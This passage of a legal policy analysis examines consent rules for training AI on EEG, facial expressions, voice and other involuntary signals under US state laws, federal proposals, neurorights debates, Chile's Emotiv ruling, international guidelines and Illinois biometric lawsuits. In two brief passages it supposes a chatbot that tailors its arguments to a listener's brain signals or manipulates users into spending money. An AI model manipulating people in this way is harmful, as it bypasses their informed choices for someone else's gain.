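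Connecticut and Vermont define consent much as the GDPR does. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance* (2026, S.71) requires a clear affirmative act, which need not be in writing. Accepting broad terms of use does not count, nor does agreement obtained through "dark patterns", designs that undermine a person's choice. Withdrawing consent must be at least as easy as giving it, and the company must stop processing the data within 15 days of withdrawal. Because the law counts storage as processing, the company arguably can't keep the recordings after that.

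Both states' laws exclude people acting as employees or contractors, so an AI company could record its paid annotators' EEG, as Donoso proposes, without following these consent rules. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans emotion recognition at work even if the workers consent. California's privacy law covers workers but gives them only the weaker right to limit how their data is used. Connecticut and Vermont also exempt research that follows federal rules on human subjects, which would cover many university experiments.

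Vermont's size limits the law's reach too. The law applies to companies that handled the sensitive data of at least 3,000 Vermont residents in the previous year. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this a low bar for new companies because it doesn't depend on revenue. But Vermont has only about 650,000 residents, so a company whose customers were spread evenly across the United States would need around 1.6 million of them to have 3,000 in Vermont. Connecticut has no minimum for companies that handle sensitive data, so in principle its law covers a company that handles one user's EEG.

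### What the laws require for training

In Connecticut and Vermont, a company's use of neural data must be reasonably necessary for its purposes, even with the user's consent. Cooley gives the example of an app that uses brain signals to help people concentrate. Training a model to improve the same app might meet this requirement, because better software is part of what the customer signed up for. Cooley considers it much harder to justify training another company's AI on the recordings. By this reasoning, a headset maker that sold meditation sessions would struggle to justify using its customers' EEG to train a general chatbot.

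The company might try to avoid the problem by telling buyers from the start that training a chatbot is one of its purposes. The two laws could treat this differently, because Vermont ties necessity to the purposes for which a company *collected* the data, while the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) ties it to the purposes for which the company *processes* the data. If training is the purpose of the processing, the recordings are almost by definition necessary for it, and Connecticut's test adds little. The company would still need specific consent in both states.

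Vermont's law also contains an exemption that could weaken the consent rule for training. It allows companies to use data internally to "conduct internal research to develop, improve, or repair products, services, or technology". A company might argue that training its next chatbot qualifies. A critic could respond that a model released to the public is a product, not internal research, and that the company's reading would let it ignore a user's refusal. The company would have to prove that the exemption applied and that its use of the data was necessary and proportionate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) describes Vermont's exceptions as consistent with those in other states' privacy laws, so the question is likely to arise elsewhere.

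Companies can avoid these rules by making the data impossible to link to a person. Removing names wouldn't be enough if the EEG itself could still identify people. Rewards with no link to any account, such as "this answer scored 0.2", would be much more likely to meet this standard.

Connecticut and Vermont also require a company's privacy notice to state whether it collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models. This is the only rule in either law that mentions such training directly. It covers all personal data, so a company that trained a chatbot on smiles or pupil size would have to disclose the training even though it didn't need opt-in consent. But the company could probably comply by saying that it trains language models on personal data, without mentioning either. The rule doesn't apply to other kinds of AI, such as Zhuang and colleagues' self-driving program.

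Montana's genetic privacy law is clearer. It requires separate express consent for uses beyond a product's main purpose, and a 2025 amendment extended its protections to neural data. Someone who agreed to let a headset monitor their sleep would therefore have to agree separately to let the company train a chatbot on the recordings. However, the law may not apply to most companies that make headsets.

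California regulates training through risk assessments. Under rules that took effect in January 2026, a business must assess the privacy risks before it processes sensitive information, which includes neural data, and before it processes personal information that it intends to use to train emotion-recognition technology. The second requirement can apply to a smile or a tone of voice. Businesses that were already doing such training have until the end of 2027 to complete an assessment.

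The rule plainly covers training a network to recognise satisfaction in a face. It is less clear whether it covers a developer that buys such a network and uses its output to reward a chatbot, because the developer could argue that it is training a chatbot, not an emotion-recognition system. A risk assessment also happens inside the company and doesn't give the user a choice. Connecticut and Vermont require assessments for processing sensitive data too. Vermont's attorney general can demand them during an investigation, but the public can't see them.

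### The rules Vermont removed

Vermont came close to passing stricter rules in a separate bill, H.814. The original version would have created privacy standards for neural data and banned electronic devices from bypassing people's conscious decision-making without their consent (Vermont General Assembly, 2026). Cooley (2026), in a survey of bills introduced early that year, reported that H.814 would have required companies to delete neural data within a set time after someone withdrew consent, and would have let individuals sue.

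The ban on bypassing conscious decisions could have been especially relevant to AI that adapts to involuntary signals. For example, a chatbot that changed its arguments according to a listener's brain activity might influence the listener without their noticing. A court would have had to decide whether this bypassed the listener's decision-making or was just effective persuasion.

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which the governor signed in May, recognises rights to "mental and neural data privacy", freedom of thought, and protection from unauthorised access to a person's brain activity. But it places no duties on companies and sets no penalties. The state's AI advisory council must recommend further protections by 15 January 2027.

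The binding rules are in S.71, signed a month later. People can ask a company to delete their data, and the company normally has 45 days to respond, with a possible extension of another 45. It can refuse if it stores the recordings under codes and effective controls prevent it from accessing the information that links them to names. The law doesn't mention models already trained on the recordings.

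S.71 also rules out private lawsuits. The legislature acknowledged that this leaves enforcement to the attorney general and said it might reconsider if the office didn't receive enough money. Until July 2029, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct any fixable violation before taking action against it.

### Delaware and the bills in Illinois

Delaware's governor signed House Bill 380 on 2 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before Vermont's law. The Delaware law requires opt-in consent for neural data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* (2026), processing of that data must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purposes the company has disclosed.

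Delaware has the strictest rule on sales. A company can sell sensitive data only if the consumer consents and the sale is strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer asked for. A headset maker selling customers' EEG to an AI developer would find the necessity condition very hard to meet, since the headset works without the sale. Connecticut and Vermont require only consent to the sale. Neither state counts the transfer of data in a merger as a sale, so an AI developer could still obtain the recordings by buying the headset company.

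Delaware's law may also cover some reactions that other states leave out. According to the state's announcement, *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (Delaware News, 2026), inferences count as sensitive when companies use them "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category. An inference would qualify if a company used someone's expression during a conversation to infer an illness, but probably not if it inferred only that they found a joke funny.

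Illinois has considered going further by letting people sue. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB2984* (2025) would add neural data to the identifiers covered by BIPA, the state's biometric privacy law. The bill went back to the House Rules Committee in March 2025. Cooley described two more Illinois bills introduced in early 2026:

- SB 2994 would extend the state's genetic privacy law to neural data. It would require separate consent for uses beyond a product's main purpose and allow damages of $2,500 for a negligent violation or $15,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or actual damages if higher. Like Montana's law, it excludes pupil dilation and motor activity.
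- HB 5179 would require companies to delete neural data within 30 days after someone withdrew consent, and to tell anyone who had received the data to do the same. It would presume at least $10,000 in damage from an unlawful transfer.

HB 5179 might not cover data from a headset that only records EEG, even though training requires only recordings. It covers data from a "neural device", which it defines as one capable of modifying how the nervous system responds.

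Cooley's survey also included a California bill, AB 1883, that would stop employers from using surveillance tools that recognise emotions or collect neural data. The bill would be closer to the EU's workplace ban than any of the neural data laws are, because it would cover an annotator's facial expressions, such as a smile, as well as their EEG.

### Why single out the brain?

The Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* sets out the main case for these laws. It relies on an American Medical Association resolution that describes neural data as "extremely sensitive" because they can reveal health, emotions, mental states and cognitive functioning. Supporters also argue that existing privacy laws didn't clearly protect people who bought consumer brain sensors. The health privacy law HIPAA generally covers healthcare providers and insurers, not companies that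 sell headsets directly to the public.

Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, argued more broadly that people have a property interest in their information, and that it is dangerous for it to be "sloshing around without adequate controls" (quoted in Hughes, 2025, *Connecticut expands privacy law as attorney general stresses consumer protection*). His argument would equally support protecting recordings of someone's face.

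The Neurorights Foundation advises states that protect neural data not to cover inferences from non-neural biosensor signals in the same bill. It argues that such inferences are much less sensitive, and that each type has its own industry ready to oppose regulation. It reports that the first four states to pass neural data laws all considered the broader approach and rejected it.

The political argument is strong, judging by the votes on the narrower bills:

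| State | Votes in one chamber | Votes in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 61–1 | 34–0 |
| California | 38–0 | 76–0 |
| Montana | 99–0 | 49–1 |
| Connecticut | 33–2 | 127–15 |

Connecticut's vote totals are weaker evidence of support for protecting neural data, because the bill also changed many other privacy rules. The foundation acknowledges that it wasn't involved in that bill. A law limited to brain sensors may also be easy to pass because it affects few companies, since far fewer people have an EEG headset than a webcam.

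The claim about sensitivity is harder to defend because gaze and voice recordings can reveal so much. Wei and colleagues' chatbot used heart rate and pupil size, neither of which clearly counts as neural data in any of the five states. Victory argues that inferring someone's emotions from heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech is functionally the same as measuring the nervous system directly, and may reveal more.

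A broader definition that covered every sign of nerve activity could require consent to record typing or mouse movements, because nearly everything people do involves their nervous system. Victory recommends that legislators decide which uses or outcomes concern them. For AI training, this could mean requiring consent to turn someone's involuntary reactions into rewards, whichever sensor a company used. Such a rule would treat a frown and an error-related potential alike and would not cover ordinary typing.

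One practical advantage of the current laws is that it is easier to tell whether a company has recorded EEG than whether its software has inferred an emotion from a video call. Clear rules for brain sensors could also set an example while the market is small, although states may not later extend them to more common signals. When Connecticut amended its law again in 2026, it banned the sale of precise location data, even with consent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm* (2026) lists no new protection for neural data among the changes, so companies in Connecticut can still sell a person's brain recordings if that person consents.

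### Federal law and the threat of pre-emption

No federal law specifically requires consent to train AI on neural data, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in general. If a headset maker trained on customers' recordings after promising not to, that would be a straightforward case of deception.

A company that made no promise would be harder to challenge. The FTC would have to prove that the practice was unfair, which means that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Someone whose pupil response was one of a million reward signals used in training might struggle to show an injury. The case would be stronger if the trained chatbot had manipulated users into spending money. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first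 violation of the general ban on unfair practices, though it has ordered companies to delete data and models.

In September 2025, Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act. It would direct the FTC to study how companies use neural data and recommend a national framework, but it wouldn't itself require consent. The study would also cover related signals that can reveal a person's mental state, such as eye movements, facial expressions, voice and heart rate. This broader scope reflects a concern that the narrow state definitions may leave out much of the problem.

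Federal action could also weaken the state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the ban. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also called for legislation to override state laws that conflict with his administration's policy.

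An executive order can't override a state law by itself. That requires an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The consent requirements at the core of the neural data laws also look fairly safe from measures aimed at AI, because they apply whether a company uses EEG data to train a model or to graph someone's sleep.

The provisions that deal directly with AI training are more open to challenge. The order directs officials to identify state laws that may force AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. These could include Connecticut's and Vermont's notices about training language models and California's risk assessments for emotion recognition. A state might therefore keep its consent rule for EEG headsets but lose its disclosure rule, which also covers signals such as smiles. A general federal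 privacy law could have a much larger effect because Congress could use it to replace the state consent rules as well.

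## Neurorights in constitutions and international standards

Congress could override the state neural data laws with a single act. Some scholars want to make protection for the mind harder to remove by recognising new human rights, which they call neurorights. The main human rights treaties don't list any neurorights, but Chile added protection for brain activity to its constitution in 2021. Its Supreme Court has since ordered a headset maker to delete a customer's recordings.

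### Two lists of rights

*On Neurorights* (Ienca, 2021) traces the idea of neurorights to work on "cognitive liberty" in the early 2000s, which argued that people should control their own consciousness. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) expanded this into four rights, and *It's Time for Neuro-Rights* (Yuste, Genser and Herrmann, 2021) listed five. Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist, and Jared Genser, a human rights lawyer, later worked on the audit of 30 neurotechnology companies.

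| Ienca and Andorno | Closest right on Yuste and colleagues' list | What it would protect |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive liberty | Agency | Control over one's own mind and choices |
| Mental privacy | Mental privacy | Brain information, against unwanted access or disclosure |
| Mental integrity | Identity | The mind, against harmful interference |
| Psychological continuity | Identity | A person's sense of remaining the same person |
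| None | Fair access to mental augmentation | A just distribution of technology that improves mental abilities |
| None | Protection from algorithmic bias | People, against prejudices built into technology |

Mental privacy is the neuroright most relevant to AI training. Ienca and Andorno designed it to cover brain data that are "not (or are only partly) under voluntary and conscious control". They argue that privacy is an ability as well as a right. People normally protect their privacy by deciding what to reveal, but they cannot choose which brain signals to withhold. The law would therefore have to protect the brain activity that generates the information, as well as the recording.

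The other rights would limit training less than their names suggest. Ienca and Andorno treat cognitive liberty mainly as a right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology, and someone who buys a headset for fun hasn't been coerced. Their right to mental integrity applies only when someone directly manipulates a person's neural signals without consent and causes harm. It wouldn't cover a chatbot that had learned to manipulate people, because the chatbot would affect their brains only through words.

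Ienca and Andorno concentrate on the brain because, they say, older techniques such as the polygraph measure pulse and skin conductance, which reflect mental activity only indirectly and not very accurately. But the experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that a signal may not have to be accurate to help a persuader, and EEG decoders are often unreliable too. Accuracy is therefore a weak reason to treat neural signals differently from other physiological signals.

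### Are new rights needed?

A common objection to new human rights is "rights inflation", the worry that people will take all human rights less seriously if every desirable thing becomes a right. Ienca and Andorno accept that this danger is real and apply four criteria from the legal scholar Philip Alston. A new right should reflect a fundamentally important value, add something to existing law without contradicting it, be able to attract very broad international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable duties.

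The case for a new right to cognitive liberty depends on whether existing rights leave a gap. Proponents argue that cognitive liberty can't be reduced to an existing right because every other freedom depends on it. This argument doesn't quite work, because every freedom also depends on being alive, but we don't need a new right to a beating heart when the right to life already protects it.

Critics say new neurorights are unnecessary because existing treaties already protect privacy and freedom of thought. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has 173 parties, protects privacy in Article 17 and freedom of thought in Article 18. Governments can restrict privacy for good reasons, but they can never restrict the freedom to hold a thought. The European Convention on Human Rights also protects both. A 2025 workshop report from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation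 separate from the EU, calls the Convention a "living instrument", meaning that judges can apply it to technology its drafters did not foresee.

Petra Zandonella, a legal researcher at the University of Graz, made the critics' case in a debate summarised in Digital Watch's *Neurotechnology and privacy* (2025). She questioned the benefit of separating mental privacy from the already broad right to privacy, and warned of legal uncertainty. For example, if a company inferred someone's mood from their voice, a court might first have to decide which of the two rights applied. Zandonella accepted that data protection law has gaps, but thought legislators could fill them by adding neural data to the special categories in Article 9 of the GDPR.

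In the same debate, Damian Eke of the University of Nottingham worried that neurorights could distract from more immediate problems. One is "ethics dumping", where researchers carry out questionable studies in countries with weaker oversight. A developer that needed thousands of hours of EEG could do the same.

Yuste and colleagues reply that the existing treaties are too generic. They point out that the UN's official 1988 commentary on Article 17 doesn't discuss the privacy of thoughts. They also wrongly claim that it doesn't mention technology. It requires states to regulate personal information that public and private bodies hold on computers. But nobody wrote these provisions with brain recordings in mind, and a company can exploit the uncertainty about whether they apply for years before a court settles it.

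The dispute over whether to create new neurorights is narrower than it seems. Besides a possible new treaty, Yuste and colleagues suggest that UN committees issue new commentary on how existing treaties apply to neurotechnology, which would clarify existing rights without adding any. For AI training, the choice between creating new rights and clarifying existing ones probably matters less than whether the resulting rule covers involuntary signals from outside the brain and requires separate permission to train on them.

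### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv ruling

In October 2021, Chile amended Article 19 of its constitution, which lists individual rights. The new text requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. The legislature must regulate the use of technology on people and, in particular, protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. The amendment doesn't mention "neurorights" or adopt either list.

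Guido Girardi, who had championed the amendment as a senator, brought the first major case after leaving office. He had bought an Insight, a wireless EEG headset made by the US company Emotiv. To use it, he had to create an account and accept Emotiv's terms. The headset recorded his brain activity, and Emotiv stored the recordings in its cloud. Because Girardi used the free licence, he couldn't export his recordings.

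Girardi complained that Emotiv could keep his data for scientific and historical research even if he closed his account. He argued that this exposed him to risks including hacking, re-identification, and the unauthorised reuse or sale of his brain data. Emotiv relied on the consent users give when they accept its terms and privacy policy. It also argued that the data it kept for research were anonymised and had therefore become statistics it could use freely.

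On 9 August 2023, the Supreme Court reversed a lower court's decision and ruled for Girardi, finding violations of his constitutional rights to physical and mental integrity and to privacy. Chilean law requires prior, express consent for scientific research, and the Court held that someone doesn't give this consent just by buying a device and agreeing to terms as a customer. It ordered Emotiv to delete everything the company had stored about Girardi's use of the headset. It also told Chile's health and customs authorities to examine whether the sale of the headset and the handling of its data complied with the law.

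The ruling is important for AI training because companies often rely on the two arguments that failed for Emotiv. A headset maker that wanted to train a decoder on its customers' recordings could point to a clause in its terms, or remove the names and claim that the data were no longer personal. The Court was stricter on the second argument than the GDPR, which doesn't apply to truly anonymous data.

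However, the case wasn't about AI training, and the Court didn't find that Emotiv had trained a model on Girardi's recordings. The Court held more broadly that information collected for one purpose can't be put to another unless the person knows about the new use and approves it. That reasoning would make it difficult for a company to avoid needing consent by arguing that improving a commercial product isn't scientific research and so isn't covered by the law on research consent.

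The remedy was also narrow. A judgment in Chile binds only the parties to the case, so Emotiv didn't have to delete other customers' recordings. The order covered stored data but didn't address what should happen to any model already trained on it.

Both sides of the neurorights debate can cite the ruling in their favor. The Court cited the new protection for brain activity, and without it a case about a consumer headset might have received less attention. But the Court also relied on the older right to privacy and on a 2006 research law that already required express consent, so it might well have reached the same result without the amendment.

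### UNESCO's Recommendation

No recent international text on neurotechnology can by itself force a company to ask for consent. The broadest is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's 194 member states adopted in November 2025. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes it as "non-binding guidance" on which countries can base their own policies.

The Recommendation applies to more signals than the American neural data laws. According to a UNESCO guide, it covers neural data and any other data "that can be used to infer mental states", such as eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance. Frowns and tone of voice would presumably qualify too. The Neurorights Foundation advised American states against such a broad scope, but countries can agree to it more easily because the Recommendation isn't binding.

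The Recommendation's definition is so broad that, read literally, it could cover every chat log, because ordinary text can reveal mental states, sometimes better than a sensor can.

UNESCO's guide asks countries to adopt policies that protect such data, for example by requiring "explicit opt-in or a legal basis" before anyone collects, processes or shares them. Under this wording, a legal basis can replace opt-in, so a company could train on the data without asking anyone if a country's law lets it rely on its legitimate interests, as the GDPR often does. The guide contains no specific rule on training AI models.

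Its advice on consumer products is weaker still in one respect, because it asks countries to make sure that devices such as smart earbuds with neural sensors have simple opt-out features.

For workplaces, the guide calls for opt-in consent, consultation with workers, and a right to opt out at any time. An AI company could therefore record its annotators' EEG while they rated answers if they agreed without pressure. The EU's ban on emotion inference at work is stricter.

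The Recommendation also asks countries to ban the manipulative use of neural data in recommender systems and restrict its use for "nudging", according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. UNESCO's guide adds a concern about "closed-loop environments", which are systems that respond to a person's signals and so change the signals they receive next, as a chatbot does when it adapts to a listener's pulse. Countries are asked only to "address" the questions these systems raise, which leaves them almost complete freedom in how to respond.

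UNESCO's recommendations are non-binding, but they can influence binding law. Inside Privacy notes that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU AI Act, and suggests that regulators might cite its new recommendation when they enforce existing privacy laws.

### The Council of Europe's draft guidelines

The Council of Europe's guidelines would be more closely tied to binding law because they interpret Convention 108, its data protection treaty. They are based mainly on the updated version, Convention 108+, which isn't yet in force. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026) counts 34 ratifications by June, four short of the 38 needed. The committee responsible for the guidelines planned to adopt them at its 18–20 November 2026 meeting, but it is unclear whether it did.

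The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neurosciences* (2025) contain a clearer rule on reuse than UNESCO's guide. Any use of neural data beyond the original purpose "requires renewed consent" unless the data can no longer identify anyone. A headset maker that had collected EEG for sleep tracking would have to ask users again before training a chatbot on it. The exception would allow the anonymisation argument that failed in Chile, although, according to the draft, supposedly anonymous brain data can sometimes be traced back to a person.

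The 2025 draft also covers research whose full purpose isn't known when the data are collected. Under the draft, researchers should ask for consent in stages as the work develops, rather than once for everything. This would suit AI training, since a person who agrees to help train a sleep decoder can't know what the developer will want to build three years later.

A later version, the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neuroscience and neurotechnologies* (2026), focuses more on inferences. It lists emotion recognition and predictions about a person's "intentions, preferences or future behavior" as possible sources of heightened risk. A reward based on EEG usually depends on one of these, because a developer has to infer from the signal whether the person liked the answer. But the sentence calling for additional safeguards was still in square brackets,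 which usually mark wording that negotiators haven't agreed on.

The 2026 draft also defines "mental information" to include what wearable sensors and behaviour reveal, and calls for stronger protection when it could expose sensitive facts about someone. If the final guidelines keep this definition, they could cover gaze and heart rate as well as EEG.

### Advice from the OECD and the EU's ethics group

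In October 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a non-binding policy analysis of neurodata. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that it includes a study of 16 neurotechnology companies in six countries. The companies distinguished "inferred data", such as an AI model's conclusions about someone's emotions, from the physiological recordings behind them. A company that deleted its EEG recordings but kept a satisfaction score inferred from them for each answer, to use as a training reward, would still hold inferred data.

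The OECD recommends clearer rules on how to classify neurodata and who is responsible for them, along with common standards and secure ways to share data. LaCasse reports no specific recommendation on consent to AI training. One OECD analyst said a "one-size-fits-all approach" was unlikely to work because companies use the data so differently. Genser noticed that almost none of the 16 companies in the study reported any contact with data protection authorities, although they dealt with medical device regulators. The regulators best placed to ask what happens to customers' recordings may therefore know little about these companies.

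A report by the UN Secretary-General warns that courts could one day use data from gaming or wellness devices as evidence, according to UN News' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026). A company that keeps recordings for training also keeps them available for uses like this, whatever it promised its customers about AI.

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, argues that rules about individuals' data aren't enough. Its September 2026 statement, published as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, covers the whole system of devices, models, cloud services and business practices that lets companies collect and reuse brain data. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) summarises the concern as data being "collected, combined and reused to develop AI models" in different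 settings.

The statement is advisory, and the group acknowledges that many of the capabilities it discusses are still unevenly developed. But its approach draws attention to people whom consent rules leave out, such as those who never wore a headset but use a chatbot that headset wearers agreed to help train.

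## Lawsuits under the Illinois biometric privacy law

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) lets people sue a company for $1,000 or more if it scans their face or voice without permission. Neither UNESCO nor the Council of Europe can make a company pay. When legislators passed BIPA in 2008, they had in mind fingerprint readers in shops and school cafeterias. People have since sued under it over software that analyses emotions, datasets of faces, and AI models trained on recorded speech. None of these cases is about training rewards, but they test most of the arguments a company using such rewards would need.

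### What the law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) protects "biometric identifiers", which it limits to fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the iris or retina, and scans that measure the shape of the face or hand. A signal that isn't on this list gets no protection, however much it reveals. The law also protects information based on one of these identifiers if someone uses it to identify a person. Photographs and information captured from patients in a health care setting don't count as identifiers.

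A company that handles biometric identifiers has five main duties:

- It must publish a schedule for destroying them. The deadline is when the original purpose has been satisfied or three years after the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.
- Before collecting them, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, for what specific purpose and for how long, and must obtain a written release.
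- It may not "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" them.
- It may not disclose them without consent, apart from a few exceptions such as a warrant.
- It must protect them with reasonable care.

Under the second duty, a company whose users signed a release so that an app could recognise their faces at login would need a new release before using the scans as a reward signal to train a chatbot, because the users hadn't been told about training. The first duty limits how long the company can keep the scans for possible later use.

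The law allows companies to disclose biometric data with a person's consent, but its ban on profiting from that data has no explicit exception for consent. A broad reading of the ban would stop a company from training a commercial chatbot on face scans even if every user had agreed. A federal judge has read it more narrowly in a case against Microsoft, described below.

The law protects people much less at work. An employer can make signing the release a condition of employment, so an AI company could require its annotators to accept face scans while they rate answers. The GDPR treats consent from employees as doubtful for this reason.

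### Which signals the law covers

| Signal | Does BIPA cover it? |
|---|---|
| EEG and fNIRS | No |
| Heart rate and skin conductance | No |
| Mouse movements | No |
| Gaze and pupil size | Only if the equipment also scans the iris, retina or face |
| Facial expression | Probably, if software scans the geometry of the face and the scan could identify the person |
| Tone of voice | Only if the company has a voiceprint, which courts haven't clearly defined |

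The Illinois law is almost the reverse of the neural data laws. Connecticut requires opt-in consent for EEG but not for a smile on camera. Illinois may require a written release for the smile, but it requires nothing for EEG unless its legislature passes one of the pending neural data bills.

Eye tracking is a borderline case. A tracker has to find the pupil, but it doesn't need the iris pattern that an iris scanner compares. A headset that unlocks by recognising its wearer's iris clearly makes an iris scan. One that only estimates gaze may not, although its cameras might be good enough to capture the pattern. Webcam systems raise a different problem because they may map the face to find the eyes.

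The gaze estimates themselves aren't on the Illinois law's list of biometric identifiers. Lohr and colleagues could tell thousands of people apart by their gaze, and Muhaimin and Nagarajan could recognise people by their EEG, but a signal doesn't count as a biometric identifier under the law just because it can identify someone.

### Emotion analysis in job interviews and sales training

Two federal cases in Illinois concern software that assessed people's faces without trying to identify them. In one, job applicants sued HireVue, which runs video interviews for employers, in 2022. They alleged that its software had scanned the geometry of their faces to help evaluate them, without the notice and release that the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires. HireVue had announced a year earlier that it had stopped analysing faces. In February 2024 a judge allowed most of the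 case to continue.

The other case concerned Brainshark, a maker of sales-training software. A worker alleged that she had uploaded a video of herself for her employer, and that Brainshark's software had scanned her face to assess her expressions and emotions. In September 2022, a judge refused to dismiss her case.

A truck driver won a similar ruling in *Lewis v. Maverick Transportation*, a case about a camera that monitored drivers for signs of distraction. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, the judge held that a person suing under BIPA does not have to claim that the company used the data for identification.

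In early rulings like these, judges assume that the allegations are true, so the rulings don't establish what any of the software did. They do suggest that BIPA, unlike Article 9 of the GDPR and Colorado's law, can apply even when a company doesn't use the data to identify someone. A developer that rewarded a chatbot for users' smiles would be in much the same position as HireVue. A lawsuit might go ahead even if the developer truthfully said it only wanted to know whether people were pleased.

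### Could the data identify someone?

The developer would have a better defence if its face data couldn't identify anyone. That defence succeeded in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Nelson, 2024) before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photos of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature turned each face into a string of numbers called a face signature. It compared the signature with stored templates for any of the uploader's friends who had switched on face recognition, then deleted the signature, which had existed for a fraction of a second.

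A lower court had ruled for Meta because Facebook couldn't get consent from every stranger in a photo. The appeals court rejected that reasoning, since the law protects "a person's or a customer's" data and Zellmer was a person. A company that can't get consent is therefore barred from collecting the data. This part of the ruling would help people when a stranger's smart glasses record their reactions.

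Meta won Zellmer's lawsuit. The court held that a biometric identifier must be able to identify a person, and that Zellmer hadn't rebutted Meta's evidence that a face signature couldn't identify someone who didn't use Facebook. Zellmer argued that face signatures could predict a person's age and gender, although Facebook had matched him to a woman. The court replied that knowing someone's gender rules out only about half the population.

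A company could design a product to fit this ruling, with software that labels an expression as a "frown" within milliseconds and then deletes everything else, including any face template. In the 2016 experiment that taught a program to choose grips, the software tracked only 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth, which may be too few to identify anyone. A more detailed scan would carry more legal risk, and a future plaintiff could bring the kind of expert evidence that Zellmer lacked.

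Other courts may not follow the decision. *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the Ninth Circuit isn't usually seen as the leading authority on an Illinois law, and predicts that BIPA lawsuits will slow down a lot if other courts agree with the decision.

*Delgado v. Meta* shows that the same test can work very differently for people who have accounts. An Illinois user alleged that Meta had collected her voiceprint when she used audio features on Facebook and Messenger. Meta replied that it had only ordinary recordings and had never used them to identify her. In May 2026, Judge Susan Illston refused to rule for Meta without a trial. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* quotes the central point: "BIPA applies if it could." Evidence indicated that Meta could connect recordings to users through their accounts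 and matching systems. Illston also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint requires users to enrol by submitting a voice sample.

Most chatbot users are logged in, so a chatbot maker's position would be closer to Meta's in *Delgado* than in *Zellmer*. If the *Delgado* ruling stands, a company that stored users' voices to learn from their sighs could face a BIPA claim even if it never tried to recognise anyone.

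Meta has a serious objection, because the voiceprint alleged in *Delgado* may not exist until Meta converts a recording into one. Facebook had already converted Zellmer's face into numbers, and the court considered what those numbers could be used for. If a recording counts as a voiceprint because software could convert it into one, any clear photo might count as a face scan because software could measure it, yet BIPA excludes photographs. The law has no equivalent exclusion for audio recordings, which leaves room for the judge's view. She declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

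Meta asked for permission to appeal immediately and was still pursuing the request in July 2026, according to MLex's *Meta files reply in support of quick appeal in US case* (2026). The decision sends a disputed question of fact to trial and doesn't mean that Meta broke the law.

McDonald's (2023) offered another possible distinction between speech and voiceprints when it argued in court that an automated voice agent recognised *speech*, meaning the words, and not the *speaker*. A company that measured irritation in a caller's voice could make a similar argument. But the McDonald's argument was only one side's, and after *Delgado* a court might also ask what else the company could do with the recordings.

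### Face datasets and AI training

The first BIPA cases about AI training concerned faces. In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of about a million Flickr photos with measurements of the faces in them. IBM wanted to help researchers make facial recognition work equally well for everyone. Illinois residents who had posted some of the photos, but had not agreed to have their faces measured, sued IBM, and also sued Microsoft for obtaining the dataset.

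A federal judge in Chicago allowed most of the claims against IBM to continue in 2020. In 2021 a judge in Washington state dismissed the claim that Microsoft had illegally profited from the data. He held that a company breaks this part of the law only if it gives someone else access to the data in return for something of value, and that using the data to improve a product isn't enough. Under this reading, a company could train a chatbot on face scans and sell subscriptions, provided it had the written releases and the chatbot didn't pass the scans on.

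Microsoft won the rest of the case in 2022 because Illinois law generally doesn't apply to conduct outside Illinois, and the people who downloaded the dataset for Microsoft did so elsewhere. That defence would be weaker for a company that recorded its own users. If someone in Chicago frowns at a laptop, the camera records the frown in Illinois, even if a server in another state converts it into a reward for training an AI.

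### The voice lawsuits of 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent AI cases concern voices. *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Litigation v. AI companies*, a May 2026 chart from the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists 12 cases. The table adds one more against Fireflies.AI, which makes an assistant that records and transcribes online meetings.

| Defendant | Cases | Federal courts |
|---|---|---|
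| Fireflies.AI | Cruz, Fricker, Martinez, Parrinello | Illinois (three), California (one) |
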